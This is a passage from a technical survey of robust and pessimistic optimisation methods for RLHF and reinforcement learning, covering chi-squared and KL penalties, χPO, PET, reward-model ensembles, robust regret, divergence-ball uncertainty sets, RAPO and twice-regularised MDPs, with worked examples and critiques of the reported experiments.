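The adversary can instead be limited by the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers. Let it choose any r with E_π0[(r̂ − r)²] ≤ ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst case is exactly

E_π[r̂] − ε √(1 + χ²(π‖π0))

The adversary lowers each answer's reward in proportion to π/π0, the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. The set of rewards the adversary can choose from is convex and doesn't depend on the policy. Heavy tails cause no problem as long as the mean square is finite. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, the mean square is 3, and the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

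For any positive κ, the root term is at most κ(1 + χ²)/2 + ε²/(2κ). Maximising the reward model's score minus κ/2 times the chi-squared divergence therefore also maximises a lower bound on the true reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this penalty. If scores lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the penalty makes no answer more than 1 + R/κ times as likely as it was before training. Under a KL penalty, that factor can approach e^(R/κ). When R = 1 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 11 with the chi-squared penalty and about 22,000 with the KL penalty.

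They illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible answers and n comparisons. The starting model gives a safe answer, worth ½, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, with probability 1/(2n), and otherwise gives a fourth answer, worth 0. The data may well contain neither rare answer, so suppose the reward model swaps their values. With n = 100 and κ = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.20. The chi-squared policy gives it 3% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.48. Changing κ can raise the KL policy's expected reward only to about 0.42, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the worthless rare answer also keeps the policy giving the fourth answer.

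χPO modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best KL-penalised policy satisfies r = κ log(π/π0) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fits π directly. χPO replaces log z with z + log z, where z = π/π0, which corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty.

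Huang and colleagues tested χPO and DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with a billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. After one pass through the data at κ = 0.05, the win rates against a baseline were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, well within the margin of error. After four passes, they were 48.0% and 38.0%. At κ = 0.005, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed above 50%. So the chi-squared term mainly protects against training too long or with too weak a penalty.

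*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a poor answer can lead DPO, χPO and similar methods to a very bad policy, even when the data cover the good answers well. Staying close to the starting model doesn't make the learner cautious enough about an answer that appears only once in the data.

The chi-squared penalty also works without training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the returned answers eventually get worse as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an overrated answer. Their alternative keeps each answer with a probability proportional to max(0, r̂ − λ), where r̂ is the answer's score and λ is a threshold estimated from another batch of samples. This approximates the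 chi-squared policy, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method kept its gains.

### The most pessimistic reward that fits the comparisons

The sets so far depend on distance from the starting model. One can also use the comparisons directly and let the adversary choose any reward model that predicts them almost as well as the best one does. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, replace this limit with a price:

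min over r of { max over π of (E_π[r] − E_πref[r]) + λ · loss(r) }

The loss measures how badly r predicts the comparisons. Subtracting a reference policy's reward is necessary because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. The method, PET, restricts π to best-of-n sampling with some reward model. Sampling with r itself is then always the best choice, so PET only has to train the reward model.

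PET produces a cautious reward model, which an ordinary algorithm can then maximise. The experiments used the same summarisation task, billion-parameter models, and another language model as the judge. The table gives the win rate against human summaries after training with PPO, and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
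| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model failed almost completely, while training against the PET reward model gave the best result in the table. Xu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty excludes good policies that lie far from the reference. Their evidence is good, but PET's advantage over ordinary RLHF is only 0.6 points. In direct comparisons with six other methods, PET's win rates ranged from 50.1% to 72.0%. On a task of writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was known, PET scored 98.3, while DPO, the next best method, scored 95.0.

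The theorem behind PET applies to the best-of-n policy, not the PPO policy. As in the earlier reward games, a policy that maximises the worst-case reward isn't always robust, so PPO's success here is an empirical result.

### Reward-model ensembles

Training several reward models gives a direct but rough measure of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways of combining their scores for an answer: taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. In tests with a gold reward model, these methods improved best-of-n performance by up to 70% and always reduced overoptimisation under PPO.

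Taking the minimum separately for each answer lets the adversary pick a different ensemble member for each one. Suppose two members score two answers as (1, 0) and (0, 1), as in the earlier two-action example. The minimum is 0 for both answers, so the learner has no reason to mix them, although mixing them equally would guarantee an expected score of ½ against either member.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules from one game. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for an answer. The adversary picks another distribution Q and pays κ KL(Q‖p). The worst case is

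−κ log E_p[exp(−r/κ)]

As with the KL conjugate earlier, the value approaches the mean for large κ and the minimum for small κ. For a normal distribution, it is exactly the mean minus σ²/(2κ). The κ here measures trust in the reward distribution and need not equal the weight on the policy's KL penalty, though Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity.

The variance rule can be far too cautious when the distribution isn't normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. With κ = 0.2, the exact formula gives about −1.7. The variance formula gives −5.2, which is lower than any member's score. Small ensembles also estimate variance badly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71%. If every member overrates the same answer, the ensemble's scores don't reflect any uncertainty.

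Uncertainty lowers the effective reward when the policy is chosen to defend against an adversary, but uncertainty alone doesn't call for caution. Hahami and colleagues also work out a Bayesian version, which treats the policy as an inference about which answers are best. In that version the effective reward is κ log E_p[exp(r/κ)], so uncertainty raises it.

### Robust regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that worst-case reward is the wrong target. Their adversary picks a distribution over reward functions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned one, which limits how far it can move the rewards on average. The expected return depends only on the average reward, so for each prompt this is the same as choosing a list of rewards within distance δ of r̂. They measure that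 distance by the sum of absolute changes. Maximising the worst-case reward then means maximising

⟨π, r̂⟩ − δ max_i π_i

This is the earlier norm-ball penalty, applied to each prompt separately, and it takes no account of which answers score well. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the same reward. Over this set it equals

δ + max_i (r̂_i − δπ_i) − ⟨π, r̂⟩

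In the worst case, the adversary adds its whole budget δ to the reward of one answer that scores well but that the policy gives too rarely. Cutting the reward of answer j increases the regret by at most δπ_j, while raising the reward of answer k increases it by δ(1 − π_k), which is at least as large.

When three answers have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0 and δ = 2, maximising the worst-case reward makes them equally likely, while minimising worst-case regret gives them probabilities of 0.53, 0.43 and 0.03. If the scores are correct, the first policy has an expected reward of 0.6 and the second 0.88. As δ grows, both approach the uniform policy, which for a language model would mean writing random text.

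In training, the regret objective becomes a bonus for high-scoring answers with low probability. The algorithm estimates this bonus from a small group of sampled answers and rescales the probabilities within the group. It also raises δ as the policy moves away from the starting model, because a version of the inequality behind the KL guarantee bounds the average reward error by a term that grows with KL divergence.

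Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a reward model that agreed with a larger gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. They averaged results over five seeds and reported each method's highest gold score as an improvement over the starting model. None of the methods in the table had a KL penalty in its training loss. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores several answers to a prompt against one another.

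| Method | Peak gold score | Training score at that point | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Robust reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Robust regret did best, but a simpler version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled answer reached 1.17, less than plain PPO. The experiment also used the gold model to help choose δ and the other settings. Without a KL-penalised baseline, it can't show whether robust regret beats the standard method.

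### Is worst-case training too cautious?

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the basic trade-off in pessimism, which reduces the harm from overrated policies but makes the learner underrate good ones. The paper also treats staying close to the data as a crude special case of pessimism, because that approach doesn't account for how uncertain each departure is. This helps explain how the KL penalty can be both too weak against rare answers with large errors, as Huang and colleagues showed, and too strong against distant policies that the comparisons support, as PET's results suggest.

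Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result of robust reward in their experiment to excessive caution. Their results fit this explanation badly, because the robust-reward policy moved as far from the starting model as the robust-regret policy did, and its training score was slightly higher. Training seems to have moved it toward the wrong answers rather than kept it too close to the starting model.

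Their theorem in favour of regret is also narrow, because it assumes that the reward model ranks every answer correctly. It therefore doesn't cover reward hacking, which happens when the ranking is wrong. Under that assumption, robust regret earns at least as much true reward as robust reward does, but always giving the top-scoring answer would earn even more.

Another way to limit caution is to restrict what the adversary can change. Several methods apply this to DPO, with an adversary that alters the comparison data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets the adversary choose any distribution of comparisons within a KL or Wasserstein ball. With a KL ball, the adversary gives more weight to comparisons the model predicts badly, and with a Wasserstein ball it can also alter the comparisons themselves.

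*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the adversary change only the mix of prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows changes only to the probabilities that people prefer one answer to the other, on the grounds that more data will resolve the other uncertainties but won't remove the noise in human preferences. *TPO* (2026) models shifts in groups, prompts and preferences separately and covers all three with one objective.

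These methods suit a model whose future users differ from the people who labelled the data. Their guarantees cover the loss on comparisons, so they don't bound the quality of any new kind of answer the model finds during training. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the labels may be systematically wrong and that robust DPO can lower average performance.

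### What the starting model must already cover

A policy can be safe and still far from the best. Comparing it with a better policy π\* requires an assumption about how well the starting model covers π\*. The usual measure is

C = E_π\*[π\*/π0] = 1 + χ²(π\*‖π0)

If π\* always gives an answer that the starting model gives with probability p, then C = 1/p. With a suitable κ, the chi-squared policy falls short of π\* by at most a constant times ε√C. For an answer that the starting model gives once in a thousand tries, √C is about 32.

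No method can avoid this dependence in general. Huang et al. (2025) prove that for any attainable C of 16 or more, there is a true reward and a reward model for which any algorithm falls short by at least ¼ε√C. Best-of-N can do worse, with a shortfall of order ε^(2/3) even with the best N. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.05 when ε = 0.01, compared with 0.01 for a shortfall of order ε.

With a KL penalty, the shortfall from π\* depends on coverage only logarithmically, through the term κ KL(π\*‖π0), which is just 6.9κ for the one-in-a-thousand answer. The shortfall also includes the exponential error term and any amount by which the reward model underestimates π\*'s reward.

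χPO has the same kind of coverage requirement as the chi-squared policy. It also needs a policy class that contains the ideal penalised policy, and its bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. PET needs comparisons that cover the good policy and a class of reward models that contains the true one.

The per-prompt game for robust regret doesn't involve the starting model, but its budget δ must be at least as large as the total error over every possible answer. Wang and colleagues avoid this in a second analysis by weighting errors according to the training data. This again requires a coverage condition, now on the difference between policies. That condition can be, but isn't always, weaker than covering a policy by itself, because what two policies share cancels out.

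People's preferences may not follow any single reward function. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example. The goal is then a policy that does as well as possible against any rival. Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that an algorithm can fall short of this goal by a constant amount, however many comparisons it has, even when the starting model covers the winning policy well. The data also have to cover rival policies that do well against the winning one. Collecting new comparisons during training can supply the missing coverage, but it is expensive.

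## Transition probabilities within a KL ball of a model

When the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, the learner can solve the robust problem one step at a time. The value of an action is its reward plus γ times the lowest expected next-state value the adversary can produce. Designers often restrict the adversary to a KL ball of radius ε around the nominal model, which contains every distribution q over next states with KL(q‖p) ≤ ε, where p is the model's own distribution.

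### The dual of the adversary's problem

Let V(s′) be the value of continuing from the next state s′. The adversary solves

min over q of E_q[V], subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ ε

With thousands of possible next states, this is a search over thousands of probabilities. Duality turns it into a search over one number. Put a price κ on the divergence and consider

E_q[V] + κ (KL(q‖p) − ε)

Inside the ball the bracket is zero or negative, so this expression is never above E_q[V]. Its minimum over all distributions q is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, for every κ. The conjugate of the KL divergence gives that minimum in closed form, as −κ log E_p[exp(−V/κ)] − κε. The problem is convex and p lies strictly inside the ball, so the best of these lower bounds is exact:

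min over q of E_q[V] = sup over κ > 0 of { −κ log E_p[exp(−V/κ)] − κε }

The distribution that attains the minimum for a given κ is

q(s′) = p(s′) exp(−V(s′)/κ) / E_p[exp(−V/κ)]

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. If one outcome is worth κ log 2 less than another, tilting doubles its odds relative to the other. The derivative of the dual with respect to κ is KL(q‖p) − ε, so κ is easy to find. It is too low if the tilted distribution lies outside the ball and too high if the distribution lies strictly inside.

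Suppose an action succeeds with modelled probability 0.9, success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. With two outcomes the adversary chooses only the probability of success. Lowering it to 0.8 gives

KL = 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.0444

so a radius of 0.0444 lowers the guarantee from 0.9 to 0.8. The odds of success fall from 9 to 4, which means that exp(−1/κ) = 4/9 and κ ≈ 1.233.

The dual gives the same answer. At κ ≈ 1.233, the average of exp(−V/κ) is 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 = 0.5, so −κ times its log is 1.233 × log 2 ≈ 0.855. Subtracting κε ≈ 0.055 leaves 0.800. The dual gives 0.797 at κ = 1 and 0.785 at κ = 2. Every positive κ gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice only makes the guarantee looser.

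For small radii, the worst case is roughly the mean of V minus √(2ε Var(V)), or 0.811 here. So a KL ball also reduces to a penalty, but one that depends on the value function. This is consistent with the theorem of Ashlag and colleagues, which rules out penalties that depend only on the policy and the original dynamics. A robust learner prefers actions whose possible outcomes have similar values, even if the average value is slightly lower.

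### A fixed price and risk-sensitive control

A designer can also fix κ and drop the term κε. The example is then worth 0.855 at κ = 1.233. That number isn't a guarantee by itself, but it gives one for every distribution q, inside or outside the ball:

E_q[V] ≥ 0.855 − 1.233 KL(q‖p)

Rescaling the rewards changes how cautious a learner with a fixed κ is, unless the designer rescales κ as well, but it doesn't affect a learner with a fixed radius. Suppose success is worth 10 instead of 1. With the radius fixed at 0.0444, the adversary still lowers the chance of success to 80%, and the guarantee is 8. With κ fixed at 1.233, the adversary lowers the chance of success to 0.3%, at a divergence of 2.28, and the penalised value is only 2.84.

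The fixed-κ formula is older than most work on robust MDPs. In 1973 David Jacobson studied noisy linear systems in which the controller minimises the expected exponential of a quadratic cost. The exponential gives more weight to very high-cost runs, so the approach became known as risk-sensitive control. Jacobson showed that the best controller also solves a game without noise, in which an opponent chooses the disturbances and incurs a quadratic penalty for them. The KL divergence explains why the penalty is quadratic, because shifting the mean of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ by m produces a divergence of m²/(2σ²).

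The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used this game in 2001 to describe decision-makers who doubt their own models. In one version, an adversary replaces the model and incurs a penalty of κ per unit of KL divergence. In another, the adversary must keep the KL divergence within a fixed limit. If κ is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, the two versions lead to the same decision, though they can rank other policies differently.

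### A budget for each step or for the whole trajectory

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, and the learner earns a reward of 1 only if all ten succeed. Under the model, the learner succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. An adversary with a KL radius of 0.0444 at every step can lower each chance to 0.8, so the guaranteed success probability is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. If 0.0444 instead limits the KL divergence over the whole trajectory, the guarantee is 0.21.

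A total budget of 0.444 for a trajectory gives a guarantee of zero, so it is not equivalent to ten separate budgets of 0.0444, even though divergences add up over the trajectory. With a total budget, the adversary can save its budget for the trajectories that would otherwise succeed, so making failure certain takes a divergence of only log(1/0.65) ≈ 0.43.

A single budget shared across states suits an error with one cause, such as a wrong estimate of a robot's mass, but it makes planning harder. The adversary's options in one state depend on how much of the budget it has already used in others, so the learner can't treat the steps separately.

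This difference disappears when κ is fixed and there is no discounting, because multiplying each step's divergence by κ gives the same total penalty as multiplying the summed divergence by κ. Discounting makes later rewards smaller, so an undiscounted penalty discourages the adversary more over time. Hansen and Sargent avoided this by discounting the divergences at the same rate as the rewards.

### Total-variation and chi-squared balls

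Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied two other balls, which also have one-dimensional duals. Let V_c be V with every value above a cap c lowered to c. For the total variation distance, the worst case is

max over c of { E_p[V_c] − ε (c − min V) }

The adversary takes up to ε of probability from the best outcomes and moves it to the worst state. For the chi-squared divergence, the worst case is

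max over c of { E_p[V_c] − √(ε Var_p(V_c)) }

The cap matters only if the adversary would otherwise need negative probabilities. Without the cap, the worst case is exactly the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

With radii of 0.1 for total variation and 0.111 for chi-squared, both balls give the same guarantee as the KL ball in the first example. For other modelled chances of success, the guarantees differ:

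| Modelled chance of success | KL, ε = 0.0444 | Chi-squared, ε = 0.111 | Total variation, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Events that are rare under the model mostly stay rare throughout a KL or chi-squared ball. A total variation ball allows the same increase in probability however rare the event is, even for failures that have zero probability under the model.

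### How much data each ball needs

The learner usually has to estimate p from samples. Shi and colleagues assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. Their method samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates p from the observed frequencies, and then plans for the worst case around the estimate. For S states and A actions, ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number of samples proportional to SA/(1−γ)³ to reach a given accuracy.

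For total variation, the robust problem provably never needs more data than the non-robust one, and it needs less once ε is well above 1−γ. From any state, the adversary can send the learner to the worst state with probability ε, so the values of two states can't differ by much more than 1/ε. Values in a smaller range are easier to estimate. The accuracy refers to the worst-case value, which is less sensitive to the environment's details, so needing less data doesn't mean that the learner knows its environment better.

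For chi-squared balls, the robust problem can need far more data. When ε is about 1, the amount needed grows as SA/(1−γ)⁴. Shi and colleagues' lower bound fell again for somewhat larger radii, which left open whether the problem gets easier there. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives matching bounds that keep growing in proportion to ε for all radii above about 1. It also shows that chi-squared uncertainty never reduces the amount of data needed.

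The best earlier upper bound on the data needed for KL balls came from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It is larger than the requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning by a factor of 1/(p_min(1−γ)), where p_min is the smallest non-zero probability in the model. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reduced this factor, for example from 1,000 to about 24 when γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.0444. For very small radii, robust learning with a KL ball needs no more data than ordinary reinforcement learning.

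The next table compares the three balls at γ = 0.99, using the radii that gave equal guarantees in the first example. The figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they only indicate orders of magnitude.

| Ball | Data needed, relative to ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Total variation, ε = 0.1 | about a tenth |
| KL, ε = 0.0444, p_min = 0.1 | 5 to 24 times |
| Chi-squared, ε = 0.111 | 7 to 33 times |

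Rare failures help explain the gap. If the modelled chance of failure rises from 0 to 0.001, the guarantee in the two-outcome example falls by 0.021 for the KL ball, 0.012 for the chi-squared ball and 0.001 for total variation. A learner with a few hundred samples can easily miss such a failure, which makes its KL guarantee too high by about 20 times the failure's probability.

Learning is simpler when the KL ball is very large. Putting all the probability on one outcome requires a divergence of log(1/p), where p is that outcome's modelled probability. Once ε reaches log(1/p_min), which is log 10 ≈ 2.3 in the first example, the adversary can always pick the worst outcome that the model allows. The learner then only needs to know which outcomes are possible, and Wang and colleagues show that about SA/p_min samples are enough for any accuracy.

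These results mostly assume a simulator that the learner can set to any state. *ORVIT* (2025) reaches a similar rate for chi-squared balls when the learner has to explore the nominal environment on its own. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) determines how much data is needed for total variation balls when the goal is average reward per step instead of discounted return. That amount includes an extra term containing the radius once the required accuracy is tight enough.

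### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) turns the KL dual into RAPO, a method for training simulated robots. The simulators are deterministic, so a KL ball around any one of them contains only that simulator. RAPO therefore uses an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass and friction, and treats the next state as a random draw from the ensemble.

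In each round, the policy first acts in the nominal simulator. For every state and action it visited, RAPO samples a few next states from the ensemble, and a value network estimates V for each. A second network, AdvNet, takes the state and predicts the dual variable in the form 1/κ. A bisection search then corrects the prediction to enforce the KL radius. The training target for PPO is the reward plus γ times the resulting dual value.

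RAPO also reweights the simulators, using the same exponential tilting as for next states. It scores each simulator by the average value of the next states it produces, then multiplies its weight by exp(−β × score), where β keeps the new weights within a second KL radius of the original ones. The next round samples more often from simulators in which the policy does badly.

An error in κ does limited harm because the dual is flat near its maximum. Kim and Sreenath prove that the loss grows only with the square of the error in 1/κ, and that the error always makes the target too pessimistic. Sampling errors tend to make the target too optimistic. If an action fails 10% of the time, 16 samples contain no failure in about 19% of cases, and the adversary then has no failures to reweight.

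The details of the method are less convincing. AdvNet is supposed to replace a slow search for κ, but the pseudocode still runs that search on AdvNet's output. The main text subtracts κε from the target, but the detailed pseudocode in the appendix omits this term. Omitting it would raise the target in the first example from 0.8 to 0.855, which is no longer the worst case in the ball.

Kim and Sreenath also derive the two tilts, with separate strengths, from one joint KL budget. But one budget has only one multiplier, so both tilts would have to use the same κ. With only one simulator, the adversary has no effect in their formula. Using two separate budgets is reasonable, but it defines a different game.

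Their theory also bounds how far the worst-case return can fall below the return under the nominal model. The bound grows as √ε, which they take as a reason for adjusting ε to trade off robustness and performance. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.0444, the bound on the drop is about 2,950, although no return can exceed 100.

The main experiment used Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, with five random seeds. Kim and Sreenath varied its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value, but training covered only 0.8 to 1.2 times. They compared RAPO with plain PPO, PPO with randomly varied physics (PPO-DR), RARL, which trains an explicit adversary, and EPOpt, which trains on the worst fraction of sampled environments. RAPO did about as well as PPO inside the training range, and its performance dropped much less outside it. The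 results on three other simulated robots were similar.

Removing either AdvNet or the reweighting of simulators made the policy less robust, and removing both was worst. The version without AdvNet found κ by a search with a limited number of steps, and Kim and Sreenath attribute its weaker results to that limit. Bisection converges quickly, though, so AdvNet may help for some other reason. Increasing the ensemble from 4 to 16 simulators raised the normalised return from 0.50 to 0.62 on Ant and from 0.72 to 0.78 on Hopper, but using 32 made little further difference.

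In a harder experiment, a quadrotor carried a payload on a cable along a set path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test conditions doubled both limits and the size of the random disturbances. The table gives the tracking error under both conditions and the share of test flights that crashed.

| Method | Crashes | Error, test conditions (cm) | Error, training conditions (cm) |
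|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO-DR | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's lead in accuracy is large and is probably understated because the errors exclude flights that crashed. The crash rates are less reliable. Kim and Sreenath report 20 flights per method, which can't produce rates of 12% or 16%. Zero crashes in 20 flights is also compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

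In the game that RAPO solves, the adversary can choose a different simulator at every step, but both tests kept the payload or the robot's mass fixed for a whole episode. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge this mismatch and point out that the quadrotor's random disturbances come closer to a step-by-step adversary.

### Transitions the model rules out

KL(q‖p) is infinite whenever q allows a next state to which p gives zero probability. Tilting multiplies the model's probabilities, so a zero stays zero at any radius. The dual therefore can't guarantee robustness beyond the sampled simulators, although Kim and Sreenath say it does. In tests, RAPO generalises well to heavier payloads and longer cables, but its guarantee doesn't cover them.

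Chi-squared balls have the same limitation. A total variation ball includes transitions that the model rules out, but it ignores the distance between states. If the model rules out a robot stopping either a centimetre from its target or across the room, the ball allows both outcomes up to the same maximum probability.

*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses the Wasserstein ball alongside the other three. This ball uses the distance between states to limit how far the adversary can move probability on average. Suppose the model predicts that a robot always stops 5 cm from a ledge. No KL ball around this model allows a fall. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 1 cm lets the adversary move the robot 5 cm in one case out of five, so the guaranteed probability that the robot doesn't fall is only 0.8.

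This ball also has a dual with one variable, the price λ per unit of distance:

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_p[ min over s″ of (V(s″) + λ d(s′, s″)) ] − λε }

For the robot, staying is worth 1 and falling is worth 0, so the dual is min(1, 5λ) − λ, which has a maximum of 0.8 at λ = 0.2. The inner minimum replaces each predicted next state with a worse one nearby. Finding that worse state requires a search over states, whereas the KL dual only averages over samples from the model. The designer also needs a distance that reflects how the model goes wrong. Centimetres work for a robot's position, but there is no obvious distance between an engine that runs and one that has failed.

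## Norm-bounded errors in reward and dynamics together

A KL ball measures errors in the dynamics relative to the model's probabilities, so it can't describe errors in the rewards, which aren't probabilities. A norm ball limits the numerical size of an error and works for both. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) let the rewards and the transition probabilities each move within a norm ball around the nominal model. They showed that the worst case then subtracts two penalties, one that depends on the policy and another that depends on both the policy and the value function. They called the result a twice regularised MDP. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) added learning algorithms and more experiments in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*.

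Their adversary chooses separately in each state, which makes the uncertainty set s-rectangular. In an sa-rectangular set, it also chooses separately for each action.

### The reward penalty

Write π_s for the list of action probabilities in state s, and ‖·‖ for Euclidean length. The adversary may add any list of changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_r to the rewards in that state, which changes the expected reward by Σₐ π(a|s) δ(a). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is never below −ε_r‖π_s‖, and it equals that bound when δ = −ε_r π_s/‖π_s‖. So the worst case subtracts

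ε_r ‖π_s‖

The length of π_s is 1 for a deterministic policy and 1/√A for a uniform policy over A actions, so the penalty favours randomising. For a single state, the best policy plays each action with probability proportional to max(0, r(a) − λ), where λ solves

Σₐ max(0, r(a) − λ)² = ε_r²

This λ is also the guaranteed reward, because the adversary's cuts bring every action in use down to λ and every unused action was already worth at most λ.

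In the earlier example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the best policy is deterministic up to a radius of 0.3, the gap between the two rewards.

| Radius ε_r | Probability of the better action | Guaranteed reward | Guarantee if the learner always plays the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.4 | 0.813 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| 1.0 | 0.609 | 0.259 | 0.100 |

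At a radius of 0.4, randomising raises the guarantee by 0.010 but loses 0.056 if the original rewards are right. The KL-penalised policy, by contrast, randomised at every penalty strength. The norm ball also covers errors that the KL set excludes, such as a designer overrating the first action by 0.1 while rating the second correctly.

Derman and colleagues also derive the KL and entropy penalties, but from uncertainty sets that change with the policy, whereas the norm ball is the same for every policy. When only the rewards are uncertain, the learner can estimate the gradient of its worst-case return from runs in the nominal environment, without simulating the adversary's choices.

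### The dynamics penalty

The transition probabilities out of state s form a table with a row for each action and a column for each next state. The adversary may add any table D to it, as long as the root of the sum of D's squared entries is at most ε_P. If v is the worst-case value function, this changes the expected value of the next state by

Σₐ Σₛ′ π(a|s) D(a, s′) v(s′)

Cauchy–Schwarz applies again, now to D and the table with entries π(a|s) v(s′). The sum of that table's squared entries factorises into Σₐ π(a|s)² times Σₛ′ v(s′)², so its length is ‖π_s‖‖v‖. With both kinds of error, the worst-case value satisfies

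v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − (ε_r + γ ε_P ‖v‖) ‖π_s‖

where Q(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P₀(s′|s, a) v(s′), and r₀ and P₀ are the nominal rewards and dynamics.

The bracketed term acts as a single radius, so the best policy in each state solves the same problem as in the example, with Q in place of the rewards. This policy is deterministic wherever the best action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by at least ε_r + γ ε_P‖v‖. For other norms, each penalty uses the dual norm. In an sa-rectangular set, each action's value is reduced by its own fixed amount, so a deterministic optimal policy always exists.

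### Keeping the dynamics valid

This derivation doesn't require the changed probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a good state gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state gives 0. There is only one action, and from either state the next state is equally likely to be good or bad. If the start state is also equally likely to be good or bad and γ = 0.9, the expected return is 5. Let ε_P = 0.0707, which is just enough to move 0.05 of probability from one next state to the other.

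The formula gives a worst-case return of 2.61. The adversary's best table lowers both probabilities, to a sum of about 0.90. In effect, the learner has a 10% chance of disappearing at every step and earning nothing afterwards. If the probabilities must sum to 1, the adversary does best by lowering the chance of the good state from 0.50 to 0.45, which gives a worst-case return of 4.55.

Requiring each row of D to sum to zero replaces ‖v‖ in the penalty with the spread of the values around their mean, ‖v − v̄‖. Adding the same constant to every reward then no longer changes the penalty. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lₚ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) summarises the corresponding formulas for other norms from earlier work by Navdeep Kumar and colleagues. For an L₁ ball, the spread is half the difference between the highest and lowest values.

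The probabilities must also stay non-negative. Derman and colleagues require ε_P to be smaller than (1−γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states, and no larger than a second quantity, whose interpretation they call unclear. The first limit keeps the values finite. Without it, the adversary could raise the total probability enough to cancel the discounting. This limit is 0.079 in the two-state example, but only about 0.0001 for 10,000 states and γ = 0.99.

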